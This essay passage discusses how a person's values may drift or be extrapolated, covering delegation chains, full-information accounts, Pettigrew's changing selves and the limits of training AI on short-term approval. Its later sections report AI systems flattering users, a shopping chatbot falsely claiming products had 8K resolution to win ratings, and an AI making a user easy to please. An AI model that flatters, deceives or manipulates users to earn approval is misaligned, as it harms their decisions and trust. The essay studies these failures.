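If lost values were never recovered, even very careful delegates would struggle to preserve Nora's values. For her to keep 90 percent of them for fifteen years, the daily chance of losing each one would have to be about 1 in 52,000. Weekly handovers would help if each were as safe as a daily one, since 59 percent of her values would then survive ten years. But more could go wrong in a week, and Nora would find a week harder to judge than a day.

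With recovery, the long-run share depends only on the ratio of the two rates, so noticing and repairing mistakes can matter as much as avoiding them. But we can only call a change a recovery if we know which changes are mistakes. If Nora stops caring whether her colleagues admire her, she might call it growing up, but the formula counts it as a loss because it relies on the unproven assumption that her present list of values is correct.

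The lost value would also have to be restored by delegates who no longer hold it. Someone who has stopped missing music has little reason to choose a successor who loves it. After taking his pills, Gandhi would have almost no chance of recovering the value he lost. Friends, diaries and old recordings might give Nora a better chance.

The comparison with ordinary life also leaves out how the AI searches for successors. Nora normally gets one tomorrow, which she has only partly chosen, but in the delegation chain she picks her favourite from everything the AI has considered, and she has probably overrated it. If 1,000 possible tomorrows are equally good and she judges each with a typical error of 1 point, the one she likes best will on average look about 3.2 points better than it is, compared with about 1.5 points if she has only ten to choose from. Christiano and colleagues mention a related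 danger, that the person she picks may be unusually likely to choose badly, and suggest that she could delegate to a range of people instead.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) shows how much trust a complete handover requires. Imagine first that Nora and her delegate value the same things but may hold different beliefs. She should let the delegate make every possible decision only if she "totally trusts" the delegate's expectations:

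$$\mathbb{E}\left[X \mid \text{the delegate expects } X \text{ to be at least } t\right] \ge t$$

for every quantity $X$ and every threshold $t$. So if she learned that the delegate expected a concert to earn at least £500, she would have to expect at least that much too. If their values may differ as well, then learning the delegate's beliefs and values would have to bring her round to the delegate's preferences between any two actions. Nora might be happy to agree with a rested version of herself on these terms, but not with an exhausted one.

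Handing over only some decisions takes much less trust. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, someone lets a forecaster decide whether to accept bets on rain. She thinks the forecaster is too cautious and would disagree about some of the bets, but she still does better than if she chose alone. A safer delegation chain might likewise let tomorrow's Nora arrange next week but not sell the cello.

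### Could someone steer the chain without Nora noticing?

Nora can see whether tomorrow's version of her has eaten, but she may miss a change that takes years to have any effect. Christiano and colleagues imagine a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips in the world. The marketer shows someone a carefully chosen ten-second advertisement, and five years later that person decides to devote their life to making paperclips. Nothing looks wrong at any step, and the final delegate approves. Truthful answers about things the person understands would not expose the trick, because a plan that works for reasons they can't understand looks the same to them as chance.

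Their solution assumes that such manipulation is rare unless somebody aims for it. Before seeing the advertisement, the person would have been equally happy to see many others, so the AI should consider what they would have concluded after each of them. Suppose there are 1,000 such advertisements. After seeing the one the marketer chose, the person rates a life of making paperclips at +100, but after any of the other 999 they would rate it at −10. The average is about −9.9, so the AI should not help them pursue that life, and it can conclude this without knowing how the advertisement works.

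To do this, the AI has to imagine what the marketer could have shown but didn't, and it may need to be about as sophisticated as the marketer. Christiano and colleagues describe the idea as their best current guess and say making it precise would raise many complications.

Christiano and colleagues also give a case where averaging fails. Suppose people stay sane only in a certain atmosphere, and slowly go mad in most others without anyone noticing. If the AI averages over many atmospheres, it will conclude that madness is the proper result of careful thought. They would let the AI give extra weight to conditions like those to which people are adapted. They would not simply trust whatever would happen by default, because the marketer may already be influencing it.

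Averaging can suppress learning as well as manipulation. Suppose one book in a thousand would show Nora something true and important about her life, but she can't tell in advance which one. The version of her who reads it will disagree with the 999 versions who read other books, just as the future paperclip maker disagreed with the others. The book changes her mind for good reasons and the advertisement doesn't, but an average doesn't reflect that difference.

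The AI itself might manipulate Nora, since making her easy to please may take less effort than earning the money that would let her do what she wants. Carroll and colleagues' assistant similarly soothed Alice instead of helping her eat well. Christiano and colleagues would have someone from outside a possible future judge it, so that making the people inside that future easy to please would not improve its score.

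### Would later delegates undo their own past?

Wei Dai, a programmer who writes about decision theory, raised two further problems in an online exchange with Christiano. The first was that the chain might lead to a delegate in a world that the AI considers very unlikely. An AI that seeks power only needs to predict likely futures, so it might be bad at predicting what someone in an unlikely one would say. Christiano replied that he wanted delegates to be very similar to the people who would actually exist, and ideally indistinguishable from them. He was wary of "very alien humans" because they might behave oddly and would be hard for the AI to understand.

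That reply limits how far the chain can extrapolate. If every delegate has to be someone Nora could really become under the AI's protection, the chain cannot include a Nora who has thought for a thousand years in an imaginary library. The AI has to wait for her to think in the real world, which is closer to protecting her development than to predicting its result.

Dai also asked how the AI could get the last delegate's opinion about what Nora should do today, since that delegate will be busy with their own life. The AI could copy the delegate into a simulation and explain Nora's situation, but the copy would then know it was in a simulation, which Christiano had hoped to avoid.

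Christiano's answer was to ask people only about their own futures. Each delegate says what they want next, and if the AI can't provide it, the AI goes back and considers a different earlier action. Suppose Nora, at forty, wants to take a year off to play in a quartet, and the AI finds that she can't afford it. The AI then learns that it should have helped her save more when she was twenty-five. Nora never has to judge her whole past, or even know that the AI is using her answer this way.

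But she may come to regret something in that past and keep quiet about it. Suppose she concludes at forty that she should have left the firm at thirty, but she now has a daughter who would not exist if she had left. If she told the AI about her regret, it would choose a different path, on which neither her daughter nor this version of Nora would exist, so she might say that all is well. Christiano conceded that it was not clear how to handle this.

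If people generally look for signs that a possible future is their own and then favour it, the AI loses its reason to prepare well for them, because they will approve of whatever they get. Having outsiders judge each future was meant to prevent manipulation, but it works poorly if the outsiders are protecting their own existence. Christiano thought many other ways of defining values had worse versions of this problem, and that the rest avoided it only by being vague.

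### Combining all the judgements at once

A different approach is to collect many small judgements from people as they are now and combine them directly. Stuart Armstrong proposed a plan like this in a 2019 research agenda. He wanted to rely as little as possible on a long series of experiences, to avoid order effects.

He starts with what he calls partial preferences. Nora has a partial preference when she imagines two evenings that differ in only a few ways and prefers one. It covers only the features she was thinking about and assumes everything else stays the same. An AI could find more of these preferences by asking brief hypothetical questions, chosen to change her as little as possible. It would then put the preferences on a common scale, weight them by how strongly she holds them, and combine them into one utility function. It would adjust the weights to reflect her preferences about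 her own preferences, such as wishing she cared less about status.

Suppose Nora's partial preferences favour a musician's life by 6 points for the music, and a partner's life by 5 points for the money and 4 for the status. The partner's life wins by 3. If her wish to care less about status halves the status points, the partner's life still wins by 1, but if it removes them, the musician's life wins by 1.

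This method always produces a ranking, and it has no successors that could drift away from Nora. But the result may depend on how much influence the designers give to her wishes about herself, as it does here. The method also has to apply her preferences about familiar evenings to unfamiliar lives. If Nora values time with friends, for example, it has to determine whether daily rehearsals with a quartet count. Armstrong later worked on extending concepts to new situations, and discussed this in episode 18 of the podcast AXRP (2022), using the example of "mass", which physicists had to extend when they learned about relativity. It is an open question whether a concept like friendship can be extended in only one sensible way.

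In 2024, Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman proposed a method for groups of people. As *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) explains, an AI interviews people about a difficult choice, such as how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and asks what they would pay attention to when deciding. Some people began with answers like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible", but on reflection they cared about whether she could talk to mentors with more life experience. The researchers count such a consideration as a value if people use it to make choices and don't care about it only as a means to something else.

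Participants then consider someone who moves from one value to another in a particular situation, and judge whether that person has become wiser. Each judgement adds an arrow between two values in a "moral graph". An algorithm uses the arrows to find the values that people consider wisest. These values could guide the AI's answers.

The researchers tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive questions. 89 percent of participants thought the resulting graph was fair, even if their own value wasn't ranked first. On the abortion question, values from women who had sought advice about abortion often rose to the top, although nobody had told the system to treat them as experts.

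A moral graph could help Nora with a problem that the delegation chain leaves to her future selves. She can't yet compare a young accountant's values with an experienced musician's, but people who have made that change can say what they learned. The graph can also contain several routes between the same two values, so one bad judgement need not redirect everything after it, and disagreements between routes are visible. However, the graph combines many people's opinions about what is wiser, and these may not suit her. The 89 percent figure shows that people accepted the process, which is valuable in a divided country, but they could also accept a process that picked foolish values.

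Edelman and colleagues build on the moral graph to argue for "thick models of value", which record why people value things as well as what they choose. They suggest accepting a new value only if the person can show that it improves on an old one. The new value might account for something the old one overlooked, or settle a conflict between two others. For example, someone torn between honesty and tact might find that respect for the other person explains when each should come first.

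This would supply part of what the error arithmetic lacked. The change counts as growth if Nora at forty can point to something she had misunderstood about friendship at twenty-five, but it may be drift if she can say only that she now likes working late. However, people can give convincing reasons for changes that somebody else caused, as Strandberg and colleagues' participants did for their altered answers. An AI that helped Nora find reasons for her new values might therefore strengthen changes it had caused. How to tell real moral help from subtle manipulation is an open research question, according to Edelman and colleagues.

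## If different paths of reflection end in different values, which should count?

Reflection can lead a person to different values even when nobody manipulates them. Suppose Leo, who is twenty-two, plans to read twenty books, ten by monks and ten by political reformers. If he reads the monks first, he comes to think the reformers keep busy to avoid facing themselves, and he enters a monastery. If he reads the reformers first, he comes to think the monks left other people to deal with injustice, and he goes into politics. Either way, he finishes all twenty books, believes nothing false and is glad of the life he chose.

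A simple rule could produce this. Suppose each book moves Leo 4 points towards its view if he is neutral or already leans that way, but only 1 point if he leans the other way. The ten monks' books take him 40 points towards the monastery, and the ten reformers' books then bring him back only to 30. In the reverse order, he ends up 30 points towards politics. Alternating the books doesn't help, because if he starts with a monk's book, each pair moves him 4 points towards the monastery and 1 point back, so he finishes at 30 again.

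Experiments on order effects have followed people for minutes or weeks, so nobody knows how often years of honest reflection would lead a person to different values depending on the path. If that sometimes happens, "what Leo would want after reflection" may describe more than one life.

### What would a fully informed person want?

Many philosophers have defined a person's good in roughly those terms. On a full-information account, what is good for you is what you would want for yourself if you knew all the relevant facts, including what living through each option would be like. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) gives the example of a woman who badly wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible. The marriage would not benefit her. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may also have no desire for it, even though they would love it if they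 tried it.

Richard Brandt developed one version in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He proposed that a desire is rational if it survives bringing the relevant facts to mind vividly and repeatedly. Peter Railton's version, from 1986, avoids a problem with asking what the informed person would want. If Leo wants to see a film, he should look up when it starts, but a fully informed Leo would already know and so wouldn't want to look it up. Railton therefore treats the informed Leo as an adviser and asks what he would want the actual Leo to want.

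Extrapolated volition, which some AI researchers have proposed as a target, closely resembles a full-information account, but the pseudonymous writer crazy88 and a co-author point out that it serves a different purpose. An AI would use extrapolation to find out what is good for Leo, so a few errors might not matter. A full-information account has to give an acceptable answer in every case because it defines what is good for him.

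### Can one mind sample many lives?

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel asked how anyone could become fully informed about very different lives. He argued that people can judge some experiences only by having them, and that having one experience can make it impossible to have another in the same way. For example, someone who has already kissed many people can't find out what a particular kiss would have been like as their first.

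Suppose the adviser lives Leo's possible lives one after another. By the time he reaches the monastery, he may have spent forty years in politics, and silence will mean something different to him than it would to a man of twenty-two. Even ten lives can be lived in 3,628,800 different orders, and each order might leave him with a different opinion.

The adviser could instead forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel objected that remembering a life from a very different point of view is not like living it. An adviser who suddenly recalls decades of prayer and decades of election campaigns may not understand either life as the monk or the politician did. The process might also drive him mad. Since his outlook would change over time, his advice could also depend on when Leo asked for it.

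Sobel's last worry was that someone accustomed to near-perfect knowledge might find an ordinary life so limited that he would advise Leo to die. People sometimes judge their own lives this harshly after a severe injury, because they compare their lives with what they had before.

One way to avoid both sampling methods is to simulate many Leos who developed along different paths, and let them vote and trade with one another. crazy88 and the co-author admit that none of these Leos could compare every life, and that the result might depend on who gets a vote. If two-thirds of them had read the monks first, the monastery would have an advantage unrelated to its merits.

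The blogger Gwern, in *Against utilitarianism*, identifies a different weakness in Sobel's case: it requires the adviser never to make a mistake. Stephen Campbell, whose reply Gwern summarises, would have the adviser compare lives two at a time and use points to settle ties and cycles. The ranking would be rough, as people's rankings of ice cream flavours are. Anton Tupa argues that the adviser could know what a life is like without adopting its outlook.

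These replies work better for the kisses example than for Leo's. Rough judgement is good enough when the options are about equally good, but Leo would reach opposite conclusions about how to spend his life depending on which of the two orders he reads in. Tupa's adviser could know how early monks get up and how tired they feel. It is harder for the adviser to know what prayer is like for someone who finds it worthwhile unless the adviser also sees, at least for a while, why it might be.

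### Why should you listen to your informed self?

Connie Rosati raised two further objections in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). Norlin's (1995) review of that paper illustrates the first with a person who freely points out friends' faults. The adviser needs empathy to understand how much this hurts them. But if the actual person lacks empathy, they may not care what the empathetic adviser wants, just as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order the dessert a chocolate-loving version of them would choose.

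Her other objection is that no such adviser could exist. Choosing between licorice and peach ice cream is easy because tasting one doesn't change your tastes. But someone choosing between a life of close attention to other people and a life of cheerful insensitivity is choosing which capacities to develop. To fully appreciate both lives, an adviser would have to change so completely between them that they would have no stable personality with which to prefer either.

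Norlin replies that Rosati has not proved such a person impossible, and that both objections depend on requiring the adviser to know everything. The objections are much weaker if the adviser knows only as much as the actual person could learn. This makes the adviser more familiar, but it doesn't help Leo choose, because he can learn everything in his twenty books and the order in which he reads them will still affect the values he ends up with.

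Rosati also argued that people can have ideals that conflict with their present motives, so an account based on those motives leaves out the question of what kind of person to be. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replies that a person's ideals can be among their motives. Leo's wish to become more patient, for example, is already one of his motives.

Sobel raised some of the best-known objections to full-information accounts, but he later defended their basic idea against David Enoch. Enoch had compared informing a person's desires to charging the batteries in a watch. If the right time were whatever the watch showed, there would be no reason to charge them. Likewise, Enoch argued, if desires make things good for a person, there is no reason to improve the desires first.

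Sobel answers that a desire based on false beliefs is not really for the thing itself. If Leo wants to be a monk because he imagines that monks never argue, he wants a life that doesn't exist. Information is therefore useful even if there is no independent fact about which life is best. Sobel compares this to a careful test to find someone's favourite ice cream flavour. The testers clean the person's palate and vary the order of the flavours so that the person tastes each one accurately, but they have no idea which flavour the person ought to prefer.

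He also says that informed desires don't have to feel alien. A visitor who asks locals where to eat doesn't feel threatened by the preferences their answers will produce.

This is a good answer to Enoch, but the comparison works only because tasting peach barely changes a person's taste for licorice. Trying the flavours in different orders cancels out a temporary disturbance, but Leo would become a different person depending on the order in which he read his books. Sobel acknowledged in 2009 that the problem of the first kiss was one of several he had not answered, though he still considered informed-desire accounts the most plausible available. He later defended subjectivism, the view that a person's good depends on what they want or care about, in his 2016 book *From Valuing to Value*.

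### Who chooses how to reflect?

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) examines the broader view that something is valuable for a person because they would value it after some ideal process. On this view, there is no right answer independent of the process. So if Leo's two reading orders lead him to different values, we can't find the faulty one by checking which led to the right life.

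Carlsmith imagines an altruist who learns that a certain novel, which contains no falsehoods or errors of logic, would turn them into an egoist. Before reading it, the altruist may regard it as brainwashing, but afterwards they would say it gave them insight. The ideal process of reflection has to either include the novel or leave it out, and either choice partly determines what is valuable for this person.

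Requiring full information doesn't settle which values should count. A fully informed Leo would know that the other reading order would have led him to the other life. That might make him less sure of himself, but Leo the monk could also conclude that the reformers' books would have hardened him. Carlsmith argues more generally that if people can't learn what to want for its own sake from any ordinary fact, they can't learn it from all the facts either.

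Leo could instead choose the procedure by his present attitudes. He might decide, for instance, to read the oldest books first. Carlsmith sees three difficulties with this:

- Leo may have no settled opinion about how to reflect.
- It gives his opinions about procedure priority over his opinions about lives, although both are just attitudes that he happens to have.
- It makes his opinions about procedure infallible. If he discovered that reading the oldest books first would make him stop loving his sister, he could not count this against the procedure. Most people would.

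Defining the right procedure as the one Leo would choose after ideal reflection is circular, because he would already need to know what ideal reflection involves. Accepting any procedure that the person approves of after going through it makes the test too easy to pass. It would allow both reading monks first, which the monk approves of, and reading reformers first, which the politician approves of. Even someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips could be grateful for the brainwashing. The delegation chain has a similar weakness, because every delegate might endorse the next, whichever life the chain leads to.

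Checking has no natural stopping point. Even if ten copies of Leo spent a thousand years examining each step of his reasoning, a hundred copies might find mistakes the ten had missed, and another group could then check the hundred.

### Do the paths agree enough?

This would matter much less if every reasonable procedure eventually led to about the same values. Carlsmith thinks that's possible, but that we can't assume it. The outcome depends on whether early influences fade or strengthen themselves. Under the rule for Leo's books, reading another ten pairs would take Leo from 30 points to 60, so longer reflection would move the monk and the politician further apart. If each book's influence faded over the years, the two might move closer together.

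Leo begins with no preference between his two lives, so he has less to lose than a person with firm convictions by betting that different paths of reflection agree. The bet can seem sensible because he gains by following one path if they agree, and if they don't, there was no right answer to miss. But a devoted nurse who follows a long process of reflection might give up nursing for an end that another process would have rejected.

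The paths may also agree about some things. Carlsmith thinks hardly any of his possible reflective selves would devote themselves to eating bricks or making as much helium as possible, so devoting himself to either would be a mistake. Leo's monk and politician might both want him to be honest, look after his parents and turn down a job selling cigarettes. He can rely on those judgements without deciding which of them he will become.

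Where the paths still end in different values, Carlsmith suggests that the person has to choose. Possible future selves can give advice, but they have authority over the person only if the person grants it. A friend of Carlsmith's was upset by the thought that his ideal self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answered that the friend could simply reject that self.

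This account of responsibility is attractive, but it makes the choice look arbitrary. Carlsmith doesn't fully answer that worry, though he notes that someone making such a choice need not feel indifferent, the way they would when picking between two identical tins of soup. It is also hard to find the right moment for the choice, because Leo knows too little before he reads anything and already leans one way after the first few books.

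### The starting self

Philosophers have proposed more definite answers about whose view should count. One is to trust the person as they were at the start. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he later asks her to, and in middle age he does ask.

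His wife may feel that she made her promise to the young man, and that his older self can't release her from it. The young man's request seems reasonable because he foresaw the change and had grounds to distrust it. Getting rich gives people a motive to give up on giving their wealth away.

*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) gives a modern version. Fernando can make a binding decision to give 10 percent of his pension to effective charities after he retires. He now wants to do this, but he expects that by then he will prefer to give the money to his children.

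Binding a later self looks less reasonable when the change is not a corruption. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Blandine, wanted for years to play in a band but has lost all interest and now wants to study particle physics. On the same day, friends invite her to join their band and a university offers her a place. Few people would say her old ambition obliges her to refuse the place.

Leo's starting self can't choose between the monastery and politics because he leans neither way. He can still set some terms for his reflection, such as refusing to read anything that requires him to cut off his friends. But both paths could satisfy those terms, so the order effect would remain.

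### The final self

One reason to count the values a person ends up with is that the later self usually knows more and has to live with the result. People often reason this way when they say "I'll be glad I did it". This reasoning works well when the later approval shows that the person has learned something. A child who hates practising the piano may be right to continue if nearly all adults who kept playing are glad they did, and few who quit are as glad that they quit.

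Approval is much weaker evidence when the decision produces it. In Pettigrew's example, Deborah has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high chance of aggressive cancer at around forty, a risk she can avoid by waiting three months. But if she conceives now, she will probably love that particular child so much that she would not wish to have had a different one. Her later gladness would be sincere, but it would be a poor reason not to wait.

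Another of Pettigrew's characters has the opposite problem. Cheragh could write a novel that meets her present literary standards, but writing it would raise her standards, and she would then wish she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had.

Leo will be glad of whichever life he chooses, so asking his final self can't help him decide between the two lives. Sunstein gives a similar example, in which Mary would have liked either health plan once she was enrolled in it.

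### A weighted sum of selves

Pettigrew proposes counting the values of past, present and future selves together. In simplified form, the worth of an outcome $o$ is

$$V(o) = \sum_i w_i\,u_i(o),$$

where $u_i(o)$ is how much self $i$ values the outcome, with the values that self has if the outcome happens. The weights $w_i$ add up to 1. A plan that the present self finds dreadful then scores badly even if a later self would like it, and so does a plan that a later self would hate.

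Pettigrew's Aneri, for example, can work in conservation, which suits her present values, or train for the police, where she would have little freedom. Police work would frustrate her now, but she expects that it would make her value conformity more and would then suit her very slightly better than conservation suits her now. Suppose, with invented numbers, that her present and future selves would both give conservation 7, while her present self gives police work 3 and her future self would give it 7.5. Her future self favours police work, but a weighted sum of the two selves' scores favours it only if her present self has less than a ninth of the weight.

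Leo's case is less clear. Suppose he rates the two lives like this:

| | Leo now | Leo in that life | Equal weights | One-quarter weight on Leo now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monastery | 5 | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| Politics | 6 | 8 | 7 | 7.5 |

With equal weights, the two lives tie. The monastery scores higher if Leo's present self gets less than half the weight, and politics scores higher if it gets more. So Leo can use the sum to choose only after he decides how much his future selves matter, and the monk and the politician may disagree with him and with each other about that.

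The scores also have to mean the same thing for different selves. Suppose a point from the politician represents a quarter more value than a point from the monk, perhaps because monks learn to describe small pleasures enthusiastically. The politician's 8 then becomes 10 on the monk's scale. If Leo's own scores stay the same, the method now favors politics whenever his future selves have any weight. Pettigrew devotes a chapter to such comparisons and much of the book to choosing the weights. The method is useful because it makes these decisions visible, but it doesn't make them easier.

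### Trying to become someone

All three answers take people's values as given at each date and ask how much each set should count. In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Callard (2018) considers "aspirants", people who are trying to acquire a value they don't yet fully understand. Leo may first attend night prayers partly because he likes the singing. But he also suspects that the monks have found something in prayer that he can't yet see, and he is trying to see it.

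Her account answers a puzzle she adapts from Galen Strawson. If Leo's new values follow from his old ones, he has only worked out what he already cared about. If they don't follow, it is hard to see how acquiring them could be something he did rather than something that happened to him. Endorsing the new values doesn't solve this, because Leo has to judge them by his present values. Even if he concludes that he ought to value prayer, he may still not value it.

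Callard's solution is to treat the later self as the standard for the earlier one. Whether Leo's attempts to pray succeed depends on what the experienced monk would understand about prayer, although that monk doesn't exist yet. This doesn't require the future to affect the present, since Leo's current desires and ideas still cause everything he does. Callard calls his reason for praying "proleptic", meaning that it partly makes sense to him now and will make full sense only if he succeeds.

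This answer explains better than the others why some changes look like growth. Scott Alexander's Gandhi took each pill for money and was not trying to see anything valuable in murder. Leo struggles with prayer, notices when he gets it wrong, and keeps trying to do better. That effort gives him a claim to his new values that a person who drifted into them would lack.

It doesn't tell him what to aspire to. He could put the same effort into politics, attending dull council meetings until he understood why they matter, and his standard would then be the experienced politician. A recruit to a violent movement might also work hard to acquire its values, so effort shows that a person took part in the change but isn't enough to show that the change was good.

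Leo's first book will probably determine which aspiration he takes up, so anyone who knows this and recommends a book is helping to choose his life. That person could at least tell him this while he is still neutral. He might then spend a month with the monks and a month on a campaign before reading much about either. This would not guarantee a neutral choice, because he would have to try one of them first.

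## What happens when AI systems learn from short-term approval?

Whoever recommends Leo's first book helps to shape his life, and AI systems now give this kind of advice on a huge scale. According to *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), more than a billion people use standalone AI systems each month. These systems learned what good advice looks like partly from people's quick reactions to it.

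The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps:

1. The AI system writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one.
2. A second model, called a reward model, learns to score answers in a way that fits many such choices.
3. The developers adjust the AI system so that its answers earn higher scores.

If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores $r(A)$ and $r(B)$, it usually assumes that a person will pick A with probability

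$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}.$$

A lead of 2 points then means an 88 percent chance of winning the comparison.

RLHF therefore composes many local preferences, mostly from different people, into one scale, and then applies that scale to answers nobody has judged. Like the method that fitted scores to Nora's August plans, it produces a ranking even if the judgements form a cycle.

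The people who compare an AI system's replies rarely see what happens after the user acts on one. If Nora asks whether to sign a two-year contract with her firm, a rater might spend a minute comparing two replies and would never find out how the two years went.

### What does a preference between two short clips mean?

Developers can also train a system on comparisons between short stretches of behaviour, called segments. Suppose someone watches two clips of a robot starting from the same place in a maze. In one, it collects 3 points and stops in a dead end. In the other, it collects 1 point and stops one step from a prize worth 10.

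| | Dead-end clip | Prize clip |
|---|---|---|
| Points earned during the clip | 3 | 1 |
| Most it can still earn afterwards | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 3 | 11 |

Two judges asked "Which is better?" could honestly give different answers. A judge who counts only what happened will prefer the dead-end clip, while one who considers where the robot is heading will prefer the prize clip.

This ambiguity comes from Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. They noticed that nearly all recent research assumed people judge a segment by its "partial return", which is the reward earned during it. They proposed that people judge it by its "regret" instead, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have predictable results,

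$$\text{regret} = V(\text{start}) - \left[\text{reward during the segment} + V(\text{end})\right],$$

where $V$ is the most that the robot can still earn from a given position, or in other words its continuation value. Here $V(\text{start})$ is the same for both clips, so they differ by 8 points of regret. Under the formula for choices, someone who judges by partial return picks the dead-end clip 88 percent of the time, and someone who judges by regret picks the prize clip more than 99.9 percent of the time.

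Knox and colleagues also imagine two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car is about to crash but has not touched anything yet. In the second, it avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first clip has the higher partial return, because only the scrape has reduced the reward so far.

To find out how people judge behavior, researchers collected preferences online about a delivery task. A vehicle earned 50 points for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep, with small gains and losses along the road. Regret predicted people's preferences better than partial return did, and a system that assumed people judge by regret learned to behave more as they wanted.

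They also proved that partial return can leave out information a long-term plan needs, however many comparisons people make:

- **When to stop.** Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step it takes to leave a maze. If we add 2 points to every step, comparisons between clips of equal length stay exactly the same, because both clips gain the same amount. But each step now earns 1 point, so the robot does best by never leaving.
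- **Which risks to take.** Suppose a gamble has equal chances of losing 10 points and winning some larger or smaller prize. Someone whose choices contain no noise prefers winning to staying safe, and staying safe to losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11. The gamble is worth taking only if the prize is 11.
- **How much the future matters.** If each segment is a single step, a person's discount rate has no effect on the comparisons. Someone who cares about the next ten years and someone who cares only about today could give identical answers.

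The last result matters most for AI assistants because, as Knox and colleagues note, the best-known systems for training language models treat each response as a single step.

Comparisons based on regret contain enough information to recover the best behaviour, given unlimited data. But the judge has to recognise good behaviour, and Knox and colleagues admit that judges without expertise are less likely to do so. To judge Nora's contract by regret, a rater needs to know the continuation value, which depends on where two years at the firm would lead, and wording the question more clearly does not provide that knowledge.

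A follow-up, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), examines what happens if people judge by regret but the system assumes they judge by partial return. The system then learns how far each action falls short of the best one and treats this number as an ordinary reward. The mistake often does little harm, because minimizing the shortfall still leads to good behavior. It can do serious harm if the numbers are all slightly too high, since the system may then go round in circles to collect more reward.

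### What went wrong with GPT-4o?

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it flattered them and praised bad ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

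In a longer account on 2 May, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had been keeping flattery in check. Other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, may have contributed. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI thought the combination might have made the model more sycophantic.

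Before its release, the update did well in automated tests and in trials with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users in the trials seemed to like it. The release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. The users who liked the model may have been right about how they felt, but their ratings could not show how weeks of flattery would affect them.

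This is one company's explanation of one failure. It does not separate the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes, which an experiment can do.

### Do people still approve once they know the outcome?

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise shoppers. Each chatbot could see the true features and prices of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. The researchers scored how good each purchase really was. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that lacked a required feature scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who paid £500 when a £400 product would have done scored 0.8.

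A large language model played the customer during training. When it rated the chatbot immediately after each conversation, satisfaction rose steadily, but the true value of the purchases fell below zero. The chatbot had learned to create false hopes. It told one customer who needed a television with 8K resolution that two of the products had it, when none did.

To address this, the researchers simulated what happened after the purchase and asked for the rating then. They call this reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). The model that simulates the outcome isn't given what the chatbot said to the customer, so the chatbot cannot improve the simulated outcome by exaggerating. The simulation may contain errors, but the chatbot isn't rewarded for causing them.

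They then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people, half of whom used each version. People rated the chatbot after deciding what to buy, then learned whether their purchase met the requirement and rated the chatbot again. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
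| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the choice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The chatbots seemed equally good based on immediate ratings alone. For the chatbot trained on these ratings, the ratings did not correlate significantly with the true value of the choice.

This is strong evidence for the specific problem of false expectations. But learning whether a television has 8K resolution does not change what the customer wanted. If Nora rated her contract after fifteen years, she would know much more about its effects, but she would also judge it by different preferences. A simulation of her future could show that the firm pays badly, but not whether the partner or the musician should give the rating. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough for complicated, multi-stage decisions.

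Real conversations show a similar gap between approval and possible harm. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, for patterns that might leave people less able to think and act for themselves. In some conversations, Claude supported users' stories of persecution or passed definite moral judgement on people it had heard about from only one side. In others, it wrote whole personal messages that users appeared to send word for word.

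The researchers found severe potential for such disempowerment in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. The rates were much higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and they rose over time. Users also gave higher approval ratings to interactions with more potential for disempowerment, so a company that trained its model on those ratings could make the problem worse.

The study measured potential, not what happened to people afterwards. Someone who sent a message Claude wrote may be glad of the help years later. Researchers have to ask people again to find out.

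Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension called BITE to do this. It asked people to rate conversations with AI assistants about topics such as travel, shopping and homework. If a related email later appeared in their Gmail, BITE showed them the conversation again and asked for new ratings. Eight people used it for two weeks, and it recorded 182 conversations. Participants rated 71 of them again, on average 44 hours after the first rating.

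Trust fell in 32 of those conversations and rose in 8. Relevance fell in 36 and rose in 18. One participant, who worked in real estate, confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, until one of them pointed out that it had been repealed. Another participant raised a rating after reading research papers on the same subject.

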